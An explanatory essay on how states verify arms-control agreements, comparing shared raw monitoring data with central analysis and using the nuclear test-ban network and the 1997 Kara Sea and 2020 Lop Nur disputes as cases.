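# Shared raw monitoring data with independent national analysis as a way to verify agreements

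## Who holds the evidence and who judges it

States that agree to limit a weapon or a technology usually want a way to check that the others keep to the limit, which diplomats call verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Different people can do the gathering, the analysing and the judging. Rival states can each take the measurements home, study them with their own experts and judge for themselves, or they can give the measurements to one common analyst and accept its conclusion.

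It is not obvious whether states should judge the monitoring data themselves or leave that to an international body. A state that distrusts its rival has good reason to distrust a conclusion it cannot check, but many states could do little with the raw measurements. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Ifft accepts that every party in principle has a duty to judge compliance for itself, but wonders how a country such as Bolivia could do so for technical activities in Iran. He finds that smaller states often rely on international bodies instead. He adds that since the failed search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most of the world trusts a respected international body more than any single country. That trust helps to persuade onlookers, but a rival whose own security is at stake may not find the body's judgment enough.

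The choice has come up again in proposals for agreements on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) review more than twenty ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips, but leave open which organisations should do the checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) favour national analysis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability, and they expect the United States and China to require verification based on their own analysis.

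### From sensor to political response

In an invented example, two rival states, Ardia and Belmark, have agreed to stop test-firing large rocket engines. Belmark's only test stand is in a valley with a working quarry, and a vibration sensor sits in a concrete vault beside the stand. Belmark is the monitored state and also the host state, because the sensor is on its soil and its technicians maintain it.

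The sensor takes a hundred readings a second, and these unprocessed readings are the raw data. Software turns them into a data product, a list of the moments of strong shaking with entries such as "Tuesday, 14:02, strength 5". Someone must then reach a verdict on whether Tuesday's shaking came from an engine or from the quarry, and hence whether Belmark broke the agreement. The political response comes last and can range from a polite question to withdrawal from the agreement.

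SIPRI's *Verification*, a Cold War book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the process more finely, into monitoring, processing, analysis, identification, evaluation and response, with political judgement playing a growing part as the process advances. According to SIPRI, people agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows but much less easily on what it means. States also tend to bring in other sources at the identification stage. Ardia may have a satellite photograph of a fuel lorry on the road to the stand, or an intercepted telephone call that it would never show anyone. Ifft thinks states will never pool such material completely, because intelligence services fear exposing their sources and methods. Two states that share every sensor reading may therefore still base their verdicts on different evidence.

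Negotiators can decide separately who collects the evidence, who holds it and who judges it. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, Ifft reports, an inspection team may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". The two governments decide whether a violation occurred, partly because that judgment may depend on information that isn't available at the site. A regime can also give some members more access to the evidence than others. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a central technical body collects declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and writes reports. It must then pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China, the only two countries the clause names, for their own verification efforts.

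### Four arrangements

Under purely national monitoring, there would be no sensor in the valley. Ardia would watch from outside with satellites and listening posts, which treaties call national technical means. It would keep the data to itself and judge compliance alone. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied largely on such means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. Later treaties between the two powers added data exchanges and on-site inspections without changing who judged. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes a system in which each side analyses the data for itself and takes its complaints to a joint commission, with no independent organisation above them.

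Under shared raw data with national analysis, Ardia and Belmark both receive the full stream of readings, and each draws up its own list and reaches its own verdict. The nuclear test-ban network sends its members both raw and analysed measurements and leaves the final judgement to them, according to *International Data Centre*, a description by the CTBTO, which runs the network. The Open Skies Treaty applies the same idea to aerial photographs.

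Under central analysis, a joint international office would receive the readings, analyze them and send its finding to both governments. The best-known case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants. Even this agency, as Baker and colleagues point out, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them.

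A sealed device goes further by withholding all readings from the monitoring side. In the valley, it would be a locked box containing the sensor and software, with a green light outside for "no engine" and a red one for "engine". CONFIDANTE, a nuclear warhead verification method covered by R&D World, works on this principle, letting an inspector confirm the owner's claim about an object without learning anything else. A joint AI verifier, an AI system that rival states run together, would do something similar with records far too complicated for a two-light device.

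### Missed violations and false alarms

Whoever analyses the data has to choose a detection threshold, which is the strength of shaking at which an event enters the list. Any threshold brings both missed violations, where Belmark fires an engine and no entry appears, and false alarms, where a lorry produces an entry.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 engine firings reach strength 3, and 60 of every 100 reach strength 6. Blasts and heavy lorries reach strength 3 thirty times a year but strength 6 only twice. If Belmark cheats with one firing a year, a threshold of 3 will very probably catch it, but only about 3 per cent of the alarms will be real (0.95 out of an expected 30.95). A threshold of 6 raises the share of real alarms to about 23 per cent (0.6 out of 2.6), but also raises the chance of missing the firing from 5 to 40 per cent. If Ardia's analysts prefer 3 and Belmark's prefer 6, they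 will draw up different lists from the same data even if both are honest.

SIPRI calls this trade-off unavoidable. Designers can suppress false alarms at any stage of the chain, but only by making that stage less sensitive to real violations. Alternatively, they can keep the early stages sensitive and have analysts weed out the false alarms later, which takes more skill and time. This would work in the valley, because an engine burns for a minute and a quarry blast is over in a second or two, so an expert with the readings could quickly tell most of them apart. The central office's list gives only time and strength. Ardia could produce that list itself from the readings, but once the office has discarded the durations, or dropped everything below strength 6, nobody further along the chain can recover the missing data.

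The political case for sharing is weaker. SIPRI also warns that too much stress on catching every violation overloads a system with ambiguities and suspicions, which undermines the confidence that verification should build. Two national teams examining the same readings would presumably find more oddities than one office with an agreed threshold. It is debatable whether this is a defect. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to suggest that a more ambiguous system may deter violations better and raise fewer false alarms, although American officials had wanted unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance.

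How low the threshold needs to be depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. Podvig and Woolf write that Washington and Moscow designed their treaties to reveal militarily significant violations in time for a response, and accepted that smaller ones might go undetected. A single firing in the valley would hardly change the balance between Ardia and Belmark. A programme of firings might, but it would be much harder to hide. If each firing independently has a 40 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that five firings all do is about 1 per cent.

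### Trusting the record, the sensor and the analyst

All this assumes that Ardia receives what the sensor recorded. Belmark's technicians maintain the vault and the cable, and could in principle replay Monday's quiet readings in place of Tuesday's noisy ones. The usual protection is a digital signature. The sensor holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a short string of digits from each batch of readings. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string against the readings, and the check fails if even one reading has changed. The public key cannot practically be used to make new signatures. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes monitoring equipment from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, that works this way. Each device signs all its data at the source and numbers its messages so that a deleted or repeated batch can be detected.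 It also sits in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

An older method gives the sensor and the receiver the same secret key, which is good enough when the parties trust each other. But if Ardia held the key, it could forge a record of a firing as easily as check one, and a third country could not tell whether the record came from the valley or was made up in Ardia. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommends public keys for agreements with many members. By then, Sandia researchers had worked for years on the harder case in which host and monitor each presume the other deceitful. Their solution, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, joins two or more authentication channels, so that each participant need trust only the part it contributed. Roughly, Ardia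 and Belmark would each build one signing module, and a record would count only with both signatures, so neither could forge one alone. They would not have to hide any data from each other. The host may still want to read the data before they leave the country. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes equipment that lets the host do this, and even black out passages, while the monitor remains confident that the data are authentic.

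A related tool, the hash, is useful for records that a country keeps to itself. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 64 characters, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one reading produces an entirely different hash, and nobody can practically run the formula backwards to recover the file. Suppose Belmark refuses to share its readings because they would also reveal the timetable of a nearby army depot. It can keep the readings and send Ardia a hash of each day's file. If a dispute arises later, Belmark opens the file for the day in question and Ardia recomputes the hash. A match shows that nobody has edited the file since Belmark sent the hash. It doesn't show that the readings were accurate to begin with. If the files are predictable, Ardia could work out their contents by hashing every plausible version and seeing which one matches. Belmark can prevent this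 by adding random digits to each file before hashing it.

Both tools rest on mathematics that someone may one day break. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two AI companies, announced that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the elliptic-curve signatures in Brotz's design are among the weak ones. Such weaknesses matter more for treaty records than for card payments, because governments may still dispute a file decades after the sensor signed it.

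Even an unbreakable signature proves only where a file came from and that it has not been altered. If Belmark slid a thick rubber mat under the sensor, Ardia would still receive validly signed records, but they would show almost no shaking. To trust a sensor, Ardia needs evidence from outside the file, such as seals, visits or other instruments nearby. The test-ban network combines both kinds of check. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) pairs data security with a comparison of each station's signals against the rest of the network.

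Even with a flawless record, the analyst can err or cheat when setting the threshold and deciding which entries to attribute to the quarry. With shared raw data, Ardia does not have to rely on anyone else's analyst, but it still depends on the sensor. With central analysis, it also depends on the office, which may break down or be compromised by an intruder. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the test-ban network's data centre as a potential single point of failure. With the sealed box, Ardia has to trust both the sensor and the analyst, because it never sees the readings it would need to check either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.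 By that definition, even a correct green light fails if Ardia's government does not believe it.

Belmark, for its part, worries that the box might leak information. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call Ardia's problem authentication and Belmark's certification, and note that each side would like to be the last to handle the equipment. They propose that the two sides design it together. Belmark would then certify several identical copies, and Ardia would pick one at random for use and take another home to examine. Ardia's findings would apply to the box in the valley only while the two copies remained identical, so someone would have to keep watch over every copy.

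## The nuclear test ban: one sensor network, many national data centres

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civil, in any environment. It opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, among them the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO, which remains a preparatory commission until the treaty takes effect, already operates the treaty's sensor network, the International Monitoring System, provisionally from Vienna. After almost thirty years of practice, the test ban is a good case for studying what national analysis of shared raw data requires of participating states.

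### One tremor, from the station to the capitals

On 9 October 2006, North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. About twenty minutes later, the seismic waves reached a seismometer at San Ignacio in Bolivia, on the other side of the world. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, print the recording both raw and filtered. The signal is much clearer in the filtered version, where software has removed everything except vibrations of one to two cycles a second.

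A seismic station of this kind measures ground motion in three directions at least 40 times a second and stamps the readings with the exact time. Before the data leave the site, the equipment signs each channel with a private key held in tamper-resistant hardware. In the newer data format, it then signs the whole packet as well. The station also transmits data on its own condition, including whether the vault lid is open.

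The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which transmit continuously, many of them by satellite. At least 97 per cent of their readings should reach the International Data Centre in Vienna within five minutes. Another 120 auxiliary stations, including San Ignacio, hold their readings until the centre requests them. Once the primary stations have given a rough location for an event, the centre's computers request data for the relevant period from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of it, and from more distant ones that probably recorded it too.

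In Vienna, software first searches each station's data separately. It divides the average strength of the shaking over a short window by the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a detection threshold like the one in the valley. In the sample settings Coyne and colleagues give for vertical motion at a single station, the threshold rises from 3.5 for the slowest vibrations to 6 for the fastest.

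A second program works out which detections at different stations belong to the same event. It starts from a guess at the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, and predicts when the waves should have reached each station. It then adjusts the guess to minimize the weighted sum of squared differences between predicted and observed values. These values include arrival times and, where they help, the direction and speed of the waves. The program stops when another adjustment would change the estimate by less than half a kilometre and half a second.

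Signatories receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, each based on more data than the last. Analysts then correct mistakes, add events that the software missed and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. CTBTO says this takes two days. In 2012, Coyne and colleagues put the working target at ten days and expected the 48-hour target to apply only once the treaty was in force.

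A new machine-learning program, NET-VISA, will soon assemble the draft events that analysts review. The signatories' technical working group approved it for this use in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A state that disagrees with the program's results can still analyse the same readings with its own software.

Seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear. Analysts need radioactive particles or gases, mainly xenon, to prove that, and the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. A reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects its sample. The sample does not show where the material came from, so analysts run weather models backwards to trace the path of the air.

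All of this is open to every signatory. Authorised users log in through a secure signatory account, and most governments that use the data have designated a national data centre, often an earthquake institute or a radiation agency, to receive and study them. The raw readings are useful because the bulletin leaves out some events. The International Data Centre gives each measurement of an event a weight, and includes the event only if the combined weights reach a set threshold. A state that suspects a small explosion can search the readings for weaker signals and combine them with records from its own seismometers.

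### What the treaty leaves to governments

The treaty's protocol, as published in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, entitles all parties to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to the network's data, raw or processed. They receive regular data and bulletins free of charge. The bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of any event, because the states make those judgements.

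The data centre helps to identify events by elimination. It applies standard criteria to screen out events consistent with natural causes or with ordinary human activity such as mining, and the bulletin gives a number for how well each event fits the criteria. According to Coyne and colleagues, the most effective criterion compares two measures of an event's size, one from waves that pass through the Earth's interior and the other from waves that travel along its surface. An explosion makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same interior-wave magnitude. An event that is not screened out remains unexplained, but this does not prove that it was a nuclear test.

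The secretariat is free to report what it found on a particular day. After a US official alleged that China had conducted a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, the secretariat reported finding no seismic event consistent with a nuclear explosion (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Such a statement is hard to distinguish from a verdict, even if it is not binding.

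The protocol also provides an option between national and central analysis. A state can give the data centre in Vienna its own screening criteria, and the centre must apply them automatically and return the results at no charge. The state can also ask the centre to run software the state supplies, or request an expert study of a specific event and add data from its own sources. The study's result counts as the requesting state's product, not the centre's, although every other party may see it. A government therefore doesn't need a large computing centre to get an analysis on its own terms, but it does need someone who can specify the analysis it wants.

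A government that concludes another state has carried out a nuclear test cannot settle the matter alone. Once the treaty is in force, it can seek clarification or request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's Executive Council must approve. Nationals of the accusing and accused states may not join the inspection team. The accuser has to persuade other governments with its analysis, and those without skilled analysts might have to vote on evidence they cannot check.

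### Who wanted a stronger centre

The scientific groundwork began in 1976, when non-nuclear and non-aligned states secured the creation of a Group of Scientific Experts at the disarmament talks in Geneva, partly to answer opponents who argued that nobody could verify a ban on underground explosions. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, says that the group's years of preparation, including three technical trials of seismic networks, made the later negotiations on the monitoring system easier. Formal treaty talks opened in January 1994.

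By then only the United States had run a prototype of the data centre, in Virginia. It wanted the real centre to process the readings, publish a list of detected events and archive the data, leaving all interpretation to governments. American negotiators argued that anything more would usurp the states' responsibility to assess compliance. The G-21, a group of non-aligned states, feared that most countries could not interpret so much data and would have no real part in decisions. Its members wanted readable reports, with at least a preliminary identification of events that were clearly natural. Some would have liked the centre to state when a violation had occurred, but most delegations agreed that this was a political judgement for governments.

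The dispute peaked in early 1996, when Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated the talks on the data centre, circulated three options. He presented the one closest to Washington's position as the cheapest for the organisation. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any state that wanted to participate fully in decisions, since each would have to pay for the missing analysis itself. Germany was the first Western ally to oppose the United States in public. It argued that the three options differed only in their degree of technical screening, and that doing more of it in Vienna would save money and let more states participate. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, then based a compromise on Alewine's second option, with standard screening, filters set by individual states and technical help. The United States accepted it in May.

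Johnson had campaigned for a test ban before reporting on the talks, and the book is openly critical of the American position. Still, the United States clearly had the least to gain from a strong centre because it had the best analysts, and it could reasonably worry that the centre's official identification of an event would carry weight against its own.

### The network today

The planned network has 337 facilities in 89 countries, including 321 stations and 16 laboratories that re-examine radioactive samples. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories.

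| Type of station | What it measures | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 sites, gases | 80 | 73 |

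The CTBTO has certified only 26 of the 40 planned systems for detecting radioactive gas, so coverage is thinner than the last line suggests. The gas systems matter most for underground tests, where particles may stay trapped in the rock while some of the gas leaks out.

The treaty has 187 signatories, of which 178 have ratified it. In 2025 the communications network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day, including both data from the stations and data sent to states. It links Vienna to more than 100 national data centres and national tsunami warning centres combined. The organisation's budget for the year was $139.3 million, at one euro to the dollar, and 103 of its 325 staff worked in the data centre division. An average day's traffic would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storing the data is a small problem for a poor country compared with finding people who can interpret them.

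### Why many states cannot analyse the data

A national data centre that wanted to repeat all the work done in Vienna would need specialists in earthquakes, underwater sound, infrasound, radioactivity and weather modelling, as well as secure computers and someone to maintain them. *The Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (Chaari, Agrebi and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirements into individual skills and organisational capacity, and includes a checklist that a centre can use to assess itself. The centre must also be able to advise its government, and an earthquake institute may have no experience of explaining an ambiguous signal to a foreign ministry.

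To close the gap, the CTBTO started a programme called NDCs4All in 2022. According to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, the programme helps states open secure accounts and designate national centres, trains their staff, and provides computer equipment to the least developed, landlocked and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money. By the end of 2025, 13 signatories had opened or revived accounts under the programme, 17 had set up or re-established national centres and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia were the newest to gain a centre. About 560 technical staff, station operators and experts attended the CTBTO's training events in 2025.

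These figures count accounts, rooms and course places, so they don't show how many of the new centres could examine a suspicious event on a working day and reach a conclusion their government would support. How much the centres use the data is a closer measure of that ability, and the CTBTO is now assessing it, partly by interviewing their staff.

The help also makes national analyses less independent. New centres generally use a free software package called "NDC in a box", and its program for analysing radioactive samples is the same version that the international data centre in Vienna uses. This makes results easy to compare and spares each country from writing its own tools. But a fault in the program would affect the national and central analyses alike. Anyone counting the states that have confirmed a finding would therefore need to know how many used different methods.

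### How far national analyses agree

The German national data centre has organised preparedness exercises since 2007, in which other centres investigate an invented breach of the treaty. In 2012 it gave them fictitious radioactivity readings and asked them to find the real seismic event it had chosen as the source. *The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2012* (Gestermann, Hartmann and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. Participants had to trace the air backwards to a possible source region, pick candidate events there from the Vienna bulletin, use the proportions of different xenon isotopes to estimate the timing, and compare the remaining candidates with known mining blasts. Two competent teams could reach different conclusions at any of these steps.

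The 2024 exercise used forged evidence. A fictional state, Andlantis, asked other data centres to help interpret readings that seemed to show a nuclear explosion in neighbouring Bezores. *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, by Ross, Steinberg and colleagues, describes how they simulated seismic records with the pattern of an explosion, shifted the time by two hours, invented infrasound signals, and added xenon readings that resembled those after North Korea's 2013 test. The real event was a moderate earthquake near Terceira, in the Azores. Data from the shared network showed an ordinary earthquake and normal levels of xenon, so participants who checked them could show that the accusation was false.

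This is a strong argument for giving every state the same authenticated record. Without one, third countries would have had to choose between the word of Andlantis and that of Bezores. But the organisers wrote the puzzle and its solution, so it shows that analysts can catch such a fraud but not how reliably they would.

A xenon exercise that began in December 2021 is a better source for measuring agreement. Power stations and factories that make medical isotopes release the same kinds of xenon as a bomb, so analysts have to distinguish an explosion from that background. *Advancing the Support to the Radionuclide Monitoring Verification Technology of the CTBT* (Schoemaker, Kusmierczyk-Michulec and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers added the signals of simulated explosions to real measurements from 23 stations. Participants could model only the civil background, go on to detect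 and date explosions by their own methods, or also try to locate them and estimate their strength.

*1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise 2021* (Maurer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise involving ten organisations from seven countries, including the United States, China, France and Britain. The exercise included 424 simulated explosions of one kiloton, 136 underground and 288 under water, and 103 scenarios with no explosion. All but one of the participants who attempted the detection task failed to dismiss the scenarios with no explosion, and the one that did dismiss them also dismissed many of the simulated explosions.

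That result looks odd given that most participants raised false alarms on fewer than 5 per cent of harmless samples. The likely explanation is the number of samples in each case. Twenty-three stations taking one sample a day produce 69 in three days. If an analyst has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each sample, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in the case is 1 minus 0.95 to the power of 69, or about 97 per cent.

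The probable source regions were also large, often stretching over several hundred kilometres and sometimes about 2,500, and they depended heavily on which samples a team chose to include. Estimates of when the explosion happened were right only a few per cent of the time.

The task was probably harder than a real investigation would be. Many of the underwater explosions released too little xenon for any station to detect, the measurements dated from 2014, when fewer gas systems were running, and participants had no seismic data. An analyst who knew where and when a tremor occurred would only need to check whether the xenon fits. But the shared failure on the empty scenarios weakens the expectation that many independent analyses will correct one another. Maurer and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to poor knowledge of how much xenon civil plants release. Ten teams that lack the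 same facts can all be wrong, and giving the readings to another team would not provide those facts.

### What a host state can withhold

National analysis also depends on the countries that host the stations to keep sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The station operators reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary in any case. By 20 August some of the stations were transmitting again and had begun to send the missing data.

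The accident was not a nuclear test, and nobody outside Russia has shown that the outages were deliberate. But four stations stopped sending data in the week when other governments most wanted their readings, and digital signatures cannot recover missing data. If a station keeps measuring and signing during an outage, the host country cannot alter the record before releasing it, and other states simply get the data late. If the station stops collecting air, they lose the sample permanently and depend on the wind carrying some of the material to a station in another country.

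Sharing lets all the members see when a host switches off a station, because the data centre has to report on the working condition of every station. They can then draw their own conclusions. The treaty's remedies are weaker. Under the protocol, a host must let the secretariat visit a station to check the equipment and communication links, but until the treaty takes effect, the CTBTO relies on separate agreements with each country. It has signed them with 50 of the 89 host states, and 42 are in force.

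Most interruptions have more ordinary causes, such as storms, power cuts and rodents chewing through cables. In 2025 the communication links were available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5, and the CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Host countries must pay to run their own auxiliary seismic stations, which many developing countries struggle to do, and the network relies on donors to keep some poorer members' stations running. Two auxiliary stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025. Because innocent faults take so many forms, a host could more easily disguise a deliberate interruption as one of them.

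Negotiators reduced the dependence in one case by placing a sensor in a neighbouring country. In January 1996, Russia demanded extra stations close to the main nuclear test sites, and China objected that its site at Lop Nur was already monitored more closely than the global average. According to Johnson, the compromise moved a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, and so to Lop Nur, without requiring China's explicit consent. The United States accepted a station in Nevada in place of one in California. This method works for test explosions because seismic waves cross borders, but it would do little to detect an activity that leaves no traces outside the building where it takes place.

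### Who else may see the data

Only signatory states have a right of access to the data, which excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea. Each signatory's government chooses its authorised users, who can include staff at research institutes as well as at its national data centre. The CTBTO also supplies data to tsunami warning centres under agreements with 22 states.

Scientists elsewhere can read the Reviewed Event Bulletin through the International Seismological Centre, which includes it in a bulletin open to anyone. To examine the network's own recordings, they need their university or research institution to sign a contract with the CTBTO, which gives free access to specified data. At the end of 2025 there were 28 such contracts, covering 60 users in 13 countries. Without a contract, a seismologist who doubts an entry in the bulletin has to work from the many seismometers that belong to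 other networks.

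## Two disputed tremors: the Kara Sea in 1997 and Lop Nur in 2020

Seismometers outside the treaty's network helped settle the first serious dispute over the test ban. On 16 August 1997, eleven months after the United States and Russia had signed the treaty, a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons underground until 1990. American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test and did not rule one out until November. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its desert test site. Judging by their magnitudes, the 2020 tremor was less than a fifth as strong as the one in 1997, and governments still disagree about its cause.

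### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Both send out P waves, which compress the rock and travel fastest, and S waves, which shake it from side to side and arrive later. An explosion produces a strong P wave but hardly any S waves or surface waves. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) recalls putting two seismograms in the final exam of an introductory earthquake course, where most students easily picked out the explosion.

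Smaller events are harder to classify. Their surface waves are the first to disappear into the background noise. Small explosions and earthquakes differ most clearly in their high-frequency vibrations, which fade with distance, so the station has to be fairly close. The analyst also needs recordings of known explosions and earthquakes from the same region, preferably made at the same station, because the rock that the waves pass through also alters them.

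### A tremor under the Kara Sea

In 1997 the treaty's data centre was still a prototype in Arlington, Virginia. Richards and Kim (1997) report in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that its software located the tremor about an hour after it happened. Only three primary stations had recorded it, and ARCESS, the network's nearest group of sensors, in northern Norway, was down for repairs. The software automatically fetched more data from Spitsbergen. Both its location and the one analysts published a few days later were in the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep.

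In late August *The Washington Times* reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test. Spokesmen for the State and Defense departments said the event had "explosive characteristics", and a month later other officials still called it unresolved. Russia said it was a small earthquake.

Accounts differ on what the prototype centre first reported. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), a paper from NORSAR, the foundation that runs Norway's national data centre, says that the initial analysis in Arlington allowed for a location on land and found signals like those of an explosion. But the paper also gives the centre's published coordinates, which are only about 30 kilometres (automatic) and 17 kilometres (reviewed) from NORSAR's own best estimate, a point well out to sea. Richards and Kim write that the margins of error around the location never included land,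 whichever model of the Earth's structure analysts used. They add that telling explosions from earthquakes was not the centre's job.

The most likely explanation is that the centre reported a point offshore, and that people in Washington who read its data in the first days thought the event might have happened on land. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* fits this explanation, as it reports that the US government had no consensus in August on the event's nature or location.

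### Eight extra seconds

One station outside the treaty network provided a simple check on the location. KEV, in northern Finland, belongs to a research network that the US Geological Survey runs with a group of American universities. It had also recorded the Soviet nuclear test of 24 October 1990. Richards and Kim compared the two recordings and found that the delay between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer in 1997.

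At these ranges P waves travel at roughly 8.0 kilometres a second and S waves at roughly 4.6. A P wave therefore takes 1/8.0 = 0.125 seconds to travel each kilometre and an S wave takes 1/4.6 = 0.217 seconds, so the delay between them grows by 0.092 seconds per kilometre. Eight extra seconds correspond to 8 ÷ 0.092, or about 87 extra kilometres. Richards and Kim put the 1990 explosion 1,048 kilometres from the station and the 1997 event 1,127 kilometres away. The difference of 79 kilometres is consistent with that estimate, given that both the eight seconds and the speeds are rounded.

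This calculation doesn't require knowing when the event happened, and a station clock set to the wrong time wouldn't affect it, because both waves appear on the same recording. Misreading the delay by one second would change the calculated distance by only about 11 kilometres. The delay doesn't give the event's direction from the station, but the distance is enough to show that the event did not happen where the 1990 test did.

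NORSAR reached the same conclusion using additional recordings from the whole Finnish network and from an array on Russia's Kola Peninsula. Working in parallel, NORSAR and a Russian institute, the Kola Regional Seismological Centre, each located the event independently. Their results agreed closely and put the tremor at least 100 kilometres from the test site. Gathering the additional recordings took some time because nobody had set up a way to retrieve them online.

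The analysts agreed less about the cause. Richards and Kim found that the P waves at KEV were weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake. NORSAR considered the same comparison inconclusive and could find no surface waves to measure. It thought the offshore location suggested an earthquake but did not draw a firm conclusion.

NORSAR's staff also searched the Spitsbergen recordings by eye and found a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little over four hours after the first. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but those of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect, according to Richards and Kim. The second tremor did not meet the prototype centre's criteria for listing an event, so a country that received only the centre's lists would not have known about it.

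### Washington changes its mind

On 4 November the CIA published the conclusions of an independent panel that its director, George Tenet, had convened. The panel found that the event was almost certainly unconnected with activities at Novaya Zemlya and was not nuclear, which reversed the suspicion of August. It said experts could not be certain whether the event was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. Two weeks earlier the seismologist Lynn Sykes had described a strong consensus among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that it was a small earthquake.

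The panel also disclosed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. If American officials knew this when the tremor was reported, that would help explain why they remained suspicious even after the tremor's location counted against a test. The secret information may well have made the government's verdict worse.

Richards and Kim blamed the delay partly on the way the US government handled technical advice. The prototype centre's director had the Pentagon's permission to present the data and analysis to about 200 specialists on 25 September, but then lost that permission. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate for approval two days earlier, and some people were already citing the tremor as evidence that the treaty could not be verified. The government was slow to change its mind, but because the recordings were open, outsiders could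 publish the evidence against its position, and officials then had to explain why they still doubted that evidence.

### The accusation against China

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would do so.

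The CTBTO said the same day that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich time. He saw very little possibility that it was anything except a single explosion.

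The CTBTO (2026) then reported that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far below that level, and that it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

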